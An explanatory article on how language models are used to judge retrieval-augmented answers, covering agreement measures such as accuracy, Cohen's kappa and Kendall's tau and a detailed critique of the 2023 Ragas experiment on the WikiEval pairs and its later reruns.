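# Language models as judges of answer quality: agreement with human annotators and the difficulty of judging context relevance

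## How answers built on retrieved text are judged, and how agreement with people is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A search program retrieves text that seems relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from that text. Developers use RAG where the model's own knowledge is outdated or too thin, for instance on recent events or specialised documents. Either step can go wrong, so the results need checking, and developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to do this. How far the judge can replace people depends on how closely its verdicts match theirs.

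Es, James and colleagues (2023) compared Ragas, their set of automatic measures for RAG systems, with human judgements of three qualities: whether the answer keeps to the retrieved text, whether it addresses the question, and whether the retrieved text was relevant. They found the relevance of the retrieved text the hardest to evaluate. That result could reflect a weak model, an awkward definition of relevance, a poor scoring formula or the way agreement was measured.

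### One question and three qualities

Suppose a town council runs a RAG system on its website, and a resident asks what time the Mill Street library closes on Saturday. Before any question arrives, the system has cut the council's documents into chunks, pieces of a few hundred words each, and has turned every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts of similar meaning. In the usual pipeline, as Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ragR*, the system then turns the question into an embedding too, picks the chunks whose embeddings lie closest to it, and places them in the prompt of the model that writes the answer. The text that reaches the model this way is the context. Here it might read:

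> The Mill Street library opens at 9 a.m. from Monday to Saturday. It closes at 6 p.m. on weekdays and at 1 p.m. on Saturdays. The building went up in 1904 as a corn exchange.

The model answers: "It closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays."

Faithfulness is the degree to which the claims in an answer follow from the context. This answer makes one claim and the middle sentence supports it, so it is fully faithful. Answer relevance is the degree to which an answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. In the definition of Es and colleagues, an answer also loses marks for being incomplete or for padding. This answer does well on relevance too. Context relevance is the degree to which the context contains what the question needs and, in the Ragas definition, nothing else. The context does rather badly by that definition, since the resident needed only the middle sentence. The definition is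 strict because long contexts cost money to process and models make poorer use of them, especially of information in the middle.

An answer can easily have one of these qualities and lack another. "The library building dates from 1904" is faithful to the context but doesn't help someone who wants to return a book. "It closes at 4 p.m. on Saturdays" addresses the question, but the context doesn't support it. If the search returns a page about the swimming pool and the model answers "1 p.m." from its training, the answer is relevant and true, but it is unfaithful and the context is irrelevant. Retrieving irrelevant context is not unusual. Rehman and colleagues point out that a similarity search always returns the requested number of chunks, even when none of them is relevant.

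An answer can do well on all three qualities and still be false. If the library changed its hours last month and the council did not update the page, "1 p.m." is faithful and relevant but wrong. The three qualities help a developer find which part of the system is failing. Irrelevant context means that the search needs work, and an unfaithful answer to good context means that the answering model or its instructions do.

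### Why a model does the judging

People can judge answers and the retrieved text behind them, but slowly. For the chatbot study *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, note that labelling search results also takes a lot of time and resources. The burden is especially heavy for RAG developers, because changing the chunk size, the search model or the wording of the prompt produces new contexts and new answers that someone must judge again.

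Many older automatic measures compare a system's answer with a correct one that a person wrote beforehand. A team that has just set up a RAG system on its own documents usually has no such answers, so Es and colleagues designed Ragas to need only the question, the retrieved context and the answer. A language model judge can work from these at any time and can give a written reason for each verdict.

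### Pairs and scores

Developers use a judge in one of two ways. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question, or two contexts for it, and chooses the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads a single answer or context and gives it a score or label.

Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring both have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs and sixty make 1,770. Pointwise scoring needs one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences and that scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model. A pairwise judge can also reverse its choice when the two answers swap places. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Pairwise judgments also seem more easily swayed by superficial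 features that a judge tends to favour. When Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested such features in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores.

Two pointwise scores also give a pairwise preference, and much of the later evidence uses this conversion. If a judge gives the three-sentence library context 6 out of 10 and a context with only the middle sentence 9, it has in effect chosen the shorter context. One can then compare that choice with the choice of the annotators, the people who do the same task. If both contexts get an 8, the scores show no preference to compare.

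Ties are common when a judge scores each answer separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The model used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. In direct comparison, it declared a tie on 3.9%. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the model could often still identify the better one. Direct comparison produced a choice on most of these pairs, and 78.5% of those choices were right.

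### Accuracy, and what to do with ties

Accuracy is the simplest measure of agreement:

accuracy = items on which the judge's choice matches the human one / all items

A judge that prefers the same context as the annotators in eight out of ten pairs has an accuracy of 80%. Tossing a coin would match the annotators in half the pairs on average, so an accuracy of 55% is only slightly better than chance. If "tie" is a third possible verdict, random guessing is right only 33% of the time on average.

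How ties are counted can change a judge's score considerably. If a judge is right on six of ten pairs, wrong on one and tied on three, its accuracy is 6/7, or 0.86, when ties are left out, 0.75 on average when they are broken by coin toss, and 0.60 when they count as errors. All three figures are defensible. In Landesberg's data, the gap between pointwise and pairwise judging looks modest when ties are left out (75.2% against 81.1%) and large when each tie counts as half right (60.5% against 80.6%). Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-4 on the first round of their questions. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of untied votes in both formats, but with ties included the figures were 66% for pairwise comparison and 60% for pointwise scoring.

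### Subtracting luck: Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what luck would give them:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, which equals the judge's accuracy when the other rater is the human reference. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* interprets kappa as the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing raters would achieve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

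Suppose an annotator and a judge each label the same twenty chunks, and each calls ten relevant and ten not relevant. They agree on eight relevant chunks and eight others, so Po = 16/20 = 0.80. By chance, both would say "relevant" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would say "not relevant" with the same probability, so Pe = 0.50. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Whenever at least one of two raters splits a yes-or-no label evenly, Pe is 0.50 and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 0.70 gives a kappa of 0.40, and 0.90 gives 0.80. This conversion doesn't hold when both raters use one label much more often than the other, and kappa can then be near zero even though they agree on almost everything.

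Many papers instead report correlation, which is a less strict measure because it only requires two sets of scores to rise and fall together. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too harshly, whose correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. They tested 54 models on 1,994 answers, most of them from RAG systems, with a reference answer and three expert annotators for each item. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but nine of those failed a stricter test of whether the model agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

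Pooling many questions can also inflate a judge's correlation with the reference scores. Some questions get better answers than others from every system, and a judge can raise its correlation by detecting those differences between questions. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Using GPT-5's scores to pick the best of four answers captured 21% of the gain that perfect picking would have brought. Comparing two contexts for the same question, as the Ragas experiment did, avoids this particular problem.

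### People as the yardstick

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other, so researchers usually compare the two. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers on 85% of untied votes, slightly more often than two human labellers agreed with each other (81%). When annotators disagree, no judge can match them all, and some of its apparent errors will reflect one annotator's mistake or preference.

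A judge can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other. If three labellers split two to one on an item, only one of the three possible pairs of labellers agrees, while a judge that gives the majority label agrees with two of the three labellers. A judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate just by being close to the typical opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct.

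Agreement also depends heavily on which people supply the labels. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did, so the two groups seem to have been rating different things. A figure for "agreement with humans" therefore means little without knowing who the humans were and what instructions they had.

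### Ranking systems: Kendall's tau

A developer often cares less about any single verdict than about which of several systems is best. One can let the judge rank the systems by their average scores, let the annotators do the same, and compare the two lists with Kendall's tau:

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of systems, P is the number of pairs of systems that both lists put in the same order, and Q is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. The denominator is the total number of pairs. If annotators rank four systems A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. τ is 1 for identical lists and −1 for exactly reversed lists.

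Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, translate a tau of 0.84 among 60 systems into about 8% of pairs reversed, or roughly 140 of the 1,770 pairs.

*How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023), whose title refers to sets of relevance labels, describes tau as the traditional way to check a cheaper set of labels against the full one. Tau has also been used to test automatic judges. Around 2000, the makers of Qaviar, an early automatic judge, tested it on 41 question-answering systems from TREC, the yearly retrieval evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports a tau of 0.920 between Qaviar's ranking and the official one, which was based on three human judges. For comparison, rankings from a single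 human judge averaged 0.956.

### Good rankings from poor labels

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes the two standard ways of checking a relevance judge, which are agreement on single items and agreement on rankings. The two can give very different results. For example, suppose four search systems each return one passage for each of 100 questions, and annotators label every passage relevant or not. A poor judge mislabels 40% of the relevant passages and 40% of the irrelevant ones for every system.

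| System | Relevant according to annotators | Relevant according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 56 |
| B | 60 | 52 |
| C | 40 | 48 |
| D | 20 | 44 |

For system A, the judge accepts 48 of the 80 relevant passages and wrongly accepts 8 of the 20 others, for a total of 56. The other rows are calculated the same way. Accuracy over all 400 passages is 0.60, and because the annotators' labels split evenly, kappa is 0.20. The judge still ranks the systems in the same order as the annotators do, so tau is 1.

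The errors reduce the gap between neighbouring systems from 20 passages to 4 but do not change the systems' order. Real errors would be less regular, so two neighbours could easily swap places by chance with 100 questions, but almost never would with 10,000.

This works only because the judge is equally inaccurate for every system. A judge that labels every passage correctly except for 25 of B's, which it wrongly accepts, has an accuracy of 375/400, or 0.94, and a kappa of 0.88. But B's score rises to 85, which wrongly places it first, above A, and tau falls to 0.67. For rankings, the number of errors matters less than whether they favour particular systems.

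Farzi and Dietz gave the same relevance-labelling prompt to five language models and compared their labels, on a scale from 0 to 3, with those of TREC annotators. On the 2023 data, which covered 35 search systems, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.308 for its labels and a tau of 0.911 for its ranking of the systems. FLAN-T5-large, a very small model by current standards, had a kappa of 0.062, barely above chance, but still had a tau of 0.868. On the 2020 data, its tau was only 0.717. Disagreements also affect rankings less when they are small. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), agreement on single labels varied between document collections, but most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, and tau for the rankings of sixteen systems stayed between 0.90 and 0.93.

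*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the researchers kept an initial 256 human labels and declared every remaining document irrelevant. Agreement on the labels was worse than chance, at −0.34 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, but the ranking of systems still correlated at 0.70 with the ranking from full human labels. The human labels that were kept presumably explain much of that correlation, but a rule that involves no judging should not score this well.

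A judge that agrees poorly with people on individual items may also rank systems poorly. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) preregistered a prediction that rankings would stay stable despite low agreement on items, but it failed. They had five recent models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. The median kappa was 0.22, and tau for the ranking of nine systems ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67 where they had predicted more than 0.8. GPT-6 Luna did worst, with a kappa of 0.052, about the same as FLAN-T5-large's, and a tau of 0.167, which means it put about 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

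The two studies differ in task and labels, so their kappas are only loosely comparable. Still, bias in Luna's errors probably explains part of the difference, since it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. Han and Kim caution that with nine systems, tau alone cannot distinguish biased errors from random ones, and that only one user, who may have had unusual tastes, voted on each pair.

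Tau also depends on which systems are compared. Almost any judge can rank a strong system above a very weak one, so each very weak system in the sample adds pairs that are easy to get right. When Clarke and Dietz removed the bottom 15 of 75 systems from one TREC comparison, tau dropped from 0.89 to 0.84. Balog and colleagues object that TREC typically compares dozens of very different systems, whereas a practitioner usually wants to choose between a few good ones, or between two versions of the same one. With two versions there is one pair to rank, so tau can only be 1 or −1.

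## The 2023 Ragas experiment on 50 Wikipedia questions

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 questions. For each question and each of the three qualities, they prepared two answers or two contexts, one deliberately worse than the other, and counted how often Ragas gave the higher score to the one their annotators preferred. The paper was written mainly to introduce the software and was published in 2024 among the system demonstrations of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The experiment is therefore small, and its description omits a few details that matter.

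### How Ragas calculates the three scores

The judge throughout was GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

Faithfulness takes two steps. First the judge reads the question and the answer and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements. Then it reads the context and, for each statement, writes a brief explanation followed by a yes or no on whether the context supports it. The score is the supported share:

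F = supported statements / all statements

Suppose the council's system had told the resident, "The library closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays and has free parking." The judge would probably split this into one statement about the closing time and one about parking. The context supports the first but doesn't mention parking, so F = 1/2.

The faithfulness score F depends somewhat on how finely the judge splits an answer into statements. If it turned the first half of that answer into two statements, that the library opens on Saturdays and that it closes at 1 p.m., F would rise to 2/3 although the answer is the same. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues at Ericsson (2024) changed the Ragas code to save every intermediate output and ran it on 715 questions about telecom standards. The judge sometimes spread a simple statement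 over several sentences and sometimes left a complex one whole. Even so, the faithfulness score generally agreed with their own manual evaluation.

Answer relevance works backwards. The judge sees only the answer and writes several questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns these questions and the real one into embeddings, and the score is the average similarity between them:

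AR = (sim₁ + sim₂ + … + simₙ) / n

Here n is the number of generated questions, and each sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of one generated question and the real question. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Three generated questions with similarities of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.84 give an AR of 0.90. The idea is that an answer to half the question should lead the judge to write only half the question. The judge never sees the context, so "4 p.m." scores as well as "1 p.m."

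The size of this score means little by itself because it depends on the embedding model. In the telecom study, answers by the same model averaged 0.78 with one embedding model, 0.90 with another and 0.55 with a version of the first that the team had adapted to telecom texts. This matters little when one only compares the scores of two answers. Roychowdhury and colleagues also found that some generated questions were trivial paraphrases or wrong, which is a more serious problem for such comparisons.

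Context relevance takes a single step. The judge copies out the relevant sentences from the context without changing them, or returns the phrase "Insufficient Information" if it finds none or thinks that the context can't answer the question. The score is the share of sentences copied:

CR = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context

In the paper, Es and colleagues define the extracted sentences as those that are "crucial" for answering the question, but in the prompt they request sentences that "can potentially help" answer it, which is a much looser standard. The library context has three sentences, and the middle one gives the closing times. Under the strict standard, a judge might copy only that sentence, for a score of 0.33. But the sentence begins with "It", and readers need the first sentence to know that "it" is the Mill Street library. A judge who follows the prompt could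 reasonably copy both, for a score of 0.67.

### The WikiEval pairs

Es and colleagues knew of no public dataset with human judgements of all three qualities, so they created one, WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after ChatGPT's reported training cutoff, and prioritized pages with recent edits. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a moderately difficult question that the introduction answers in full, then answered it using the introduction as context.

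This supplied a good context and a good answer for every question. The worse partner came about in a different way for each quality:

| Quality | Better text | Worse text | Annotators agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Answer written with the introduction | Answer written without any context | about 95% of pairs |
| Answer relevance | The same answer | Answer written under an instruction to be incomplete | about 90% |
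| Context relevance | The introduction | The introduction plus sentences from Wikipedia pages that link to the page | about 95% |

A few pages had no incoming links, and for these ChatGPT continued the introduction instead.

Two annotators, both fluent in English, were told what the three qualities meant and then chose the better text in each pair. They resolved disagreements by discussion. If two people disagree on 5% of pairs and the final label always matches one of their choices, each annotator matches the final labels on 97.5% of pairs on average. That is roughly the human level here for faithfulness and context relevance, and the level for answer relevance is roughly 95%. These figures slightly overstate the annotators' accuracy because they made the final labels themselves.

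The annotators had no more trouble judging context relevance than faithfulness. If the strict definition of context relevance had confused them, they would probably have disagreed more often, and on these pairs they didn't.

The pairs test only whether the judge can notice which context has extra material, because the worse context contains the whole of the better one and both can answer the question in full. The judge never has to tell a page that answers the question from a page about something else, which is probably what a developer with a failing search program would care about most.

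### The results

For comparison, Es and colleagues tried two simpler uses of ChatGPT. In GPT Score, the model reads a definition of the quality and gives each text a score from 0 to 10, with ties broken at random. In GPT Ranking, it reads the definition and both texts and picks the better one. The figures are accuracies against the annotators' labels:

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
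|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT Score | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GPT Ranking | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The researchers concluded from this that context relevance was the hardest quality to evaluate, but it scored lowest only for Ragas. Both simpler methods did worst on answer relevance, where the annotators also agreed with each other least often.

The difference comes from how much each Ragas procedure improved on GPT Score, which is a plain score. Splitting answers into statements raised accuracy by 0.23, and generating questions from the answer raised it by 0.26. Extracting sentences from the context raised it by only 0.07, or three to four pairs. GPT Score was more accurate on context relevance than on answer relevance, and Ragas reversed that order because it improved answer relevance much more. The result therefore looks more like a finding about one procedure than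 about context relevance in general.

Ragas fell short of people by about 17 points on answer relevance and 27 on context relevance, so the gap between judge and annotator is wider for contexts than the raw figures suggest. The GPT Ranking row is weak evidence for any order of difficulty, because all three of its figures are consistent with random guessing. Es and colleagues mention earlier in the paper that the order of two answers can influence a model's choice, but they don't report asking in both orders. If ChatGPT mostly picked whichever text came first, its accuracy would be near 0.5 for every quality.

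Ties complicate the GPT Score result. If 40% of the context pairs had tied, for instance, and half of those counted as correct, an overall accuracy of 0.63 would mean that the model was right on 72% of the others. The paper doesn't report how many pairs tied, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT misjudged the padded contexts or mostly gave both contexts the same score.

Later work suggests that a method could give identical scores to contexts that differ in relevance. In *ConQRet* (2024), researchers took documents that systems had retrieved to support arguments and replaced a growing share of them with random irrelevant ones. A popular method that scores context relevance directly gave the same score with 10% irrelevant content as with 50%. Scores from most of the methods that assessed the context in finer detail declined more steadily. Random documents should be easier to spot than the padding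 in WikiEval, which is about the right subject.

### How a padded context can win

Es and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on answer relevance mostly to the pairs of answers, which often differed only subtly. They attribute the lower agreement on context relevance to ChatGPT, which often had difficulty selecting the crucial sentences, especially in longer contexts.

The second explanation is plausible, but many mistakes in selecting sentences would not change which context scores higher. A judge that ignored the question and always copied out the first sentence would give a focused context of 10 sentences a score of 1/10, or 0.10, and the same context with 10 sentences of padding a score of 1/20, or 0.05. The focused context would always score higher because the padded one is always longer. The paper doesn't state how often the annotators preferred the unpadded introduction, but the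 design of the pairs makes it likely that they nearly always did. If so, this judge would have agreed with them much more often than Ragas did.

A judge that overlooks sentences in long contexts therefore isn't a problem for this test, because the omissions lower the score of the padded context, which should be lower anyway. Ragas ranks the two contexts incorrectly only if the judge extracts too much from the padded context or too little from the focused one.

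Here is an example of the first mistake:

| Context | Sentences | Extracted | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Padded | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

The judge selects the same three original sentences from both contexts. In the padded context, it also selects five of the ten added sentences because they are on topic and might help. The padded context therefore scores higher, even though the question didn't need the added text.

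More generally, let the judge extract a of the b sentences in the focused context, and c of the d sentences of padding. The padded context scores higher whenever

(a + c) / (b + d) > a / b, which is the same as c / d > a / b.

Padding raises the CR score if the judge extracts a larger share of the added sentences than of the original ones. In the example, these shares are 0.50 and 0.30. Padding can't raise the score of a context from which the judge extracts every sentence, but it can easily raise a low one. Low scores can be quite normal. When Roychowdhury and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as both the answering model and the judge, the average CR was 0.18 even where the search had found the right section of the telecom standards. Padding would raise a score of 0.18 if the judge extracted at least one in five of the added sentences.

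The prompt contributes to the error in the example. A judge that extracted only "crucial" sentences would still take three from the padded context, which gives a score of 3/20, or 0.15, and leads to the right verdict. The looser wording encourages it to take more. The padding makes this worse because it comes from pages that link to the article, and sentences from those pages will often mention the article's subject.

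The paper prints only one context pair, which shows how close such a comparison can get. The question asks when the Chimnabai Clock Tower in Vadodara, India, was completed and whom it was named after. The focused context has two sentences, one giving the tower's location and the other answering the question, so a strict judge would score it 1/2. The padded version adds a stray heading, "History", and six sentences. Two of these repeat the answer between them, one stating that the tower was built in 1896 and the other that it was named after Chimnabai I.

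A judge that copies every sentence containing part of the answer would take 3 of the 8 sentences, for a CR of 0.38, and choose correctly. If it also took the sentence about who inaugurated the tower, the score would be 4/8 and the contexts would tie, and one more sentence would make it choose wrongly. The Ragas formula favours a context that repeats the answer, because the repeated sentences are obvious ones to extract, although under the strict definition they are redundant and should count against the context.

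Roychowdhury and colleagues objected to the formula more generally. The denominator changes with the length of the retrieved section, and every sentence counts equally, however long or informative it is. They concluded that a higher score can't be assumed to be better and that the score is hard to have an intuition for. In their GPT-3.5 runs, correctly retrieved sections scored 0.18 on average and wrong ones 0.13, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.22. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from a single score about whether the search found the right section.

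A weak model, a loose prompt and a fragile ratio could each explain much of why agreement on context relevance was only 0.70. Es and colleagues didn't vary them separately or break down the results by context length, so we can't tell from their data how much each contributed.

### What 50 questions can establish

Ragas matched the annotators on 39 of 50 pairs for answer relevance and on 35 of 50 for context relevance. The claim that context relevance is the hardest of the three qualities to judge depends on this difference of four pairs.

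A difference of four pairs could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the observed result, runs from 0.65 to 0.87 for answer relevance and from 0.56 to 0.81 for context relevance (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The two ranges mostly overlap. If Ragas were equally good at judging both, with a true accuracy of 0.74, a gap of at least four pairs in either direction would still appear in about four out of ten experiments of this size. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.78 and 0.70 would require around 470 pairs for each quality.

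The evidence for a difference between faithfulness (0.95) and context relevance (0.70) is much stronger. The interval for faithfulness runs from about 0.85 to 0.98, and a gap this large would arise by chance in well under 1% of experiments. The data therefore support the conclusion that Ragas matched these annotators more often on faithfulness than on context relevance, but not a ranking of context relevance below answer relevance.

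With 50 pairs, every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.02, but 0.95 would be 47.5 pairs, and GPT Score's 0.63 on context relevance would be 31.5. The paper doesn't explain either figure. Perhaps a tie counted as half a correct choice, or the figures are averages over several runs. Es and colleagues describe how they handled ties for GPT Score but not for Ragas, even though ratios of small whole numbers tie easily. For example, an answer with one supported statement out of two has the same faithfulness as one with two out of four.

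The worse texts were made differently for each of the three qualities, and nothing ensured that they were equally hard to detect. Confidence intervals don't account for this problem either, and more questions wouldn't solve it. The 0.95 for faithfulness might have been a good deal lower if the worse answers had been correct except for one altered date, and the 0.70 for context relevance would probably have been higher if the padding had come from unrelated pages.

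### Re-running the faithfulness pairs

Other researchers have since used the faithfulness pairs to test newer judges, and their results give some idea of how easy those pairs are.

Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, wanted to know whether smaller models with downloadable weights could replace commercial ones as judges. Their procedure is close to that of Ragas: one call splits the answer into statements, another marks each as passed or failed against the context, and a program counts the results. They found too little information in the Ragas paper on how to treat ties, so they reported three figures for each judge:

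- worst case: a tie counts as an error
- middle case: a tie counts as half a correct choice
- best case: a tie counts as correct

The best case is very generous, since a judge that gives every answer the same score would get 1.00. The difference between the best and worst cases is the share of ties.

The gap between the worst and best case can be large. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.72 in the worst case and 1.00 in the best when the program forced its output into a fixed format. It got 36 pairs right, tied on 14 and never preferred the wrong answer, so it could be described as perfect or as missing more than a quarter of the pairs, depending on how ties are counted. Llama 3 70B got far more pairs right and tied on only one, scoring 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 in the worst, middle and best case.

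How the program extracted verdicts from the models' output also affected the scores. Google's Gemma 2 9B had a worst-case score of 0.92 with one search pattern and 0.82 with a slightly more permissive one. Some of this difference may be random, because the models ran at a setting that makes their output vary between runs. Still, the difference of five pairs is larger than the gap between answer relevance and context relevance in the Ragas results.

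Ispas and colleagues assumed that the original 0.95 was a best-case figure, one that counts every tie as fully correct. That can't be quite right for a single run on 50 pairs, because counting ties that way would give a whole number of correct pairs, and 0.95 of 50 is 47.5. Half credit for ties fits the figure better.

In *RAG-Zeval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same three tie rules and attributed them to the Ragas paper, which doesn't contain them. They compared their own small judge with several existing methods on the pairs, including Ragas with newer judge models. The table combines some of their results with those of Ispas and colleagues.

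| Method and judge | Tested by | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement checking, Llama 3 70B | Ispas and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Statement checking, Gemma 2 9B | Ispas and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ragas, GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Ragas, Llama 3.1 70B | Li and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| TruLens, Llama 3.1 70B | Li and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
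| ROUGE-L, no judge model | Li and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| RAG-Zeval, trained 7B model | Li and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

TruLens, an evaluation tool, has the judge score the answer without first splitting it into statements, and its scores tie on 28% of the pairs. ROUGE-L is an old measure of shared wording.

Ragas did no better with GPT-4o than Es and colleagues had reported with the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most likely reason is that there was hardly any room for improvement. The annotators agreed with each other on only about 95% of these pairs, and a few of the remaining errors may be due to debatable labels.

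RAG-Zeval's near-perfect score deserves some caution for a different reason: the model had trained on nearly the same task, though with different questions. Li and colleagues trained it to rank answers by how much they depended on a passage. They made the training answers by adjusting how strongly the passage influenced each word that a language model chose. One setting gave the ordinary answer with the passage, and another removed the passage's influence completely. WikiEval has the same contrast, between ChatGPT's answer with the introduction and its answer without it.

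### Word overlap does as well as a judge

In these re-runs, Ispas and colleagues also tried K-precision, which uses no judge model and measures the share of words in the answer that also occur in the context. It picked the right answer in 96% of pairs, slightly more often than Ragas, which did so in 95%.

An example from the Ragas paper shows why this works. The question is who directed the film *Oppenheimer* and who plays the title role. With the introduction, ChatGPT named Christopher Nolan and Cillian Murphy. Without it, ChatGPT named James Cameron and Tom Cruise. The answers differ only in these names. All 16 words of the first answer occur in the context, so its K-precision is 1.00. The four words of the wrong names do not occur there, so the second answer scores 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Choosing the answer with the higher score gives the right result here, even though K-precision only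 measures word overlap.

The choice of pages makes unsupported answers much easier to detect by word overlap. The pages covered events after the model's training, so ChatGPT often had to guess when it wasn't given the introduction, and a guessed name or date is unlikely to appear in that text by chance. Word overlap would not catch an answer that said Cillian Murphy directed Oppenheimer and Christopher Nolan starred in it, because all of those words are in the context, but a judge that checks each statement should reject both claims.

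K-precision scores also need to be compared with the second answer's score. The wrong answer about *Oppenheimer* still gets 0.75, because most of its words come from the question. Ispas and colleagues found that the scores of faithful and unfaithful answers overlapped, so it is hard to tell from one score whether an answer is faithful. Statement checking has an advantage when there is only one answer to judge. On *Oppenheimer* it would give the right answer 2/2 and the wrong one 0/2, and a developer could act on either score alone. The WikiEval accuracy figures don't reflect this advantage, because they record only which of two answers scored higher.

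In *ConSens*, Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested judges on the same pairs and then on harder material. Their own method measures how surprising the words of an answer are to a small language model with and without the context, rather than asking a model to judge the answer. If the context makes the words much less surprising, the answer probably draws on it. They compared this method with Tonic Validate, in which GPT-4 Turbo lists the main points of an answer and checks each against the context, much as Ragas does.

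Both methods reached an AUC of 0.92 on WikiEval. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen grounded answer scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrounded one, so 0.5 is chance. In a harder test, GPT-4o wrote 657 questions about biomedical abstracts, each based on two consecutive sentences, and answered them from the full abstract. Each method then scored every answer twice, once against the full abstract and once against the abstract without those two sentences. The two versions share their topic and most of their vocabulary. The GPT-4 Turbo judge's AUC fell to 0.75, while the AUC of the paper's own method was 0.93.

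The comparison is imperfect because AUC and accuracy are different measures, and because the rest of an abstract may still support part of an answer, so a judge that gives partial credit isn't necessarily wrong. But the drop in AUC from 0.92 to 0.75, with the same judge and method, is about as large as the gap between faithfulness and answer relevance in the Ragas table. At least some of faithfulness's lead in 2023 probably came from pairs that were easy to tell apart.

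Easy pairs can't fully explain the results, however, because the context pairs were easy by the same standard. Picking the shorter context would presumably have worked almost every time, just as counting shared words did for the answers. For faithfulness, the Ragas formula and the word count favored the same answer. For context relevance, the formula initially favored the shorter context, but the judge often cancelled that advantage by selecting sentences too generously.

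### The context pairs with newer models

The obvious next step would be to rerun the context pairs with a newer judge, once with the original prompt and once with a stricter one. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Ispas et al., Li et al. and Vankov et al. all used only the faithfulness part of WikiEval.

The closest substitute is *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which adapts the three Ragas scores to Romanian and uses Google's Gemini models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotations 96% of the time on faithfulness and 85% on answer relevance, while the best result for context relevance was 93%, with Gemini 3 Pro. Faithfulness still ranks first, but context relevance has moved from last to second, three percentage points behind.

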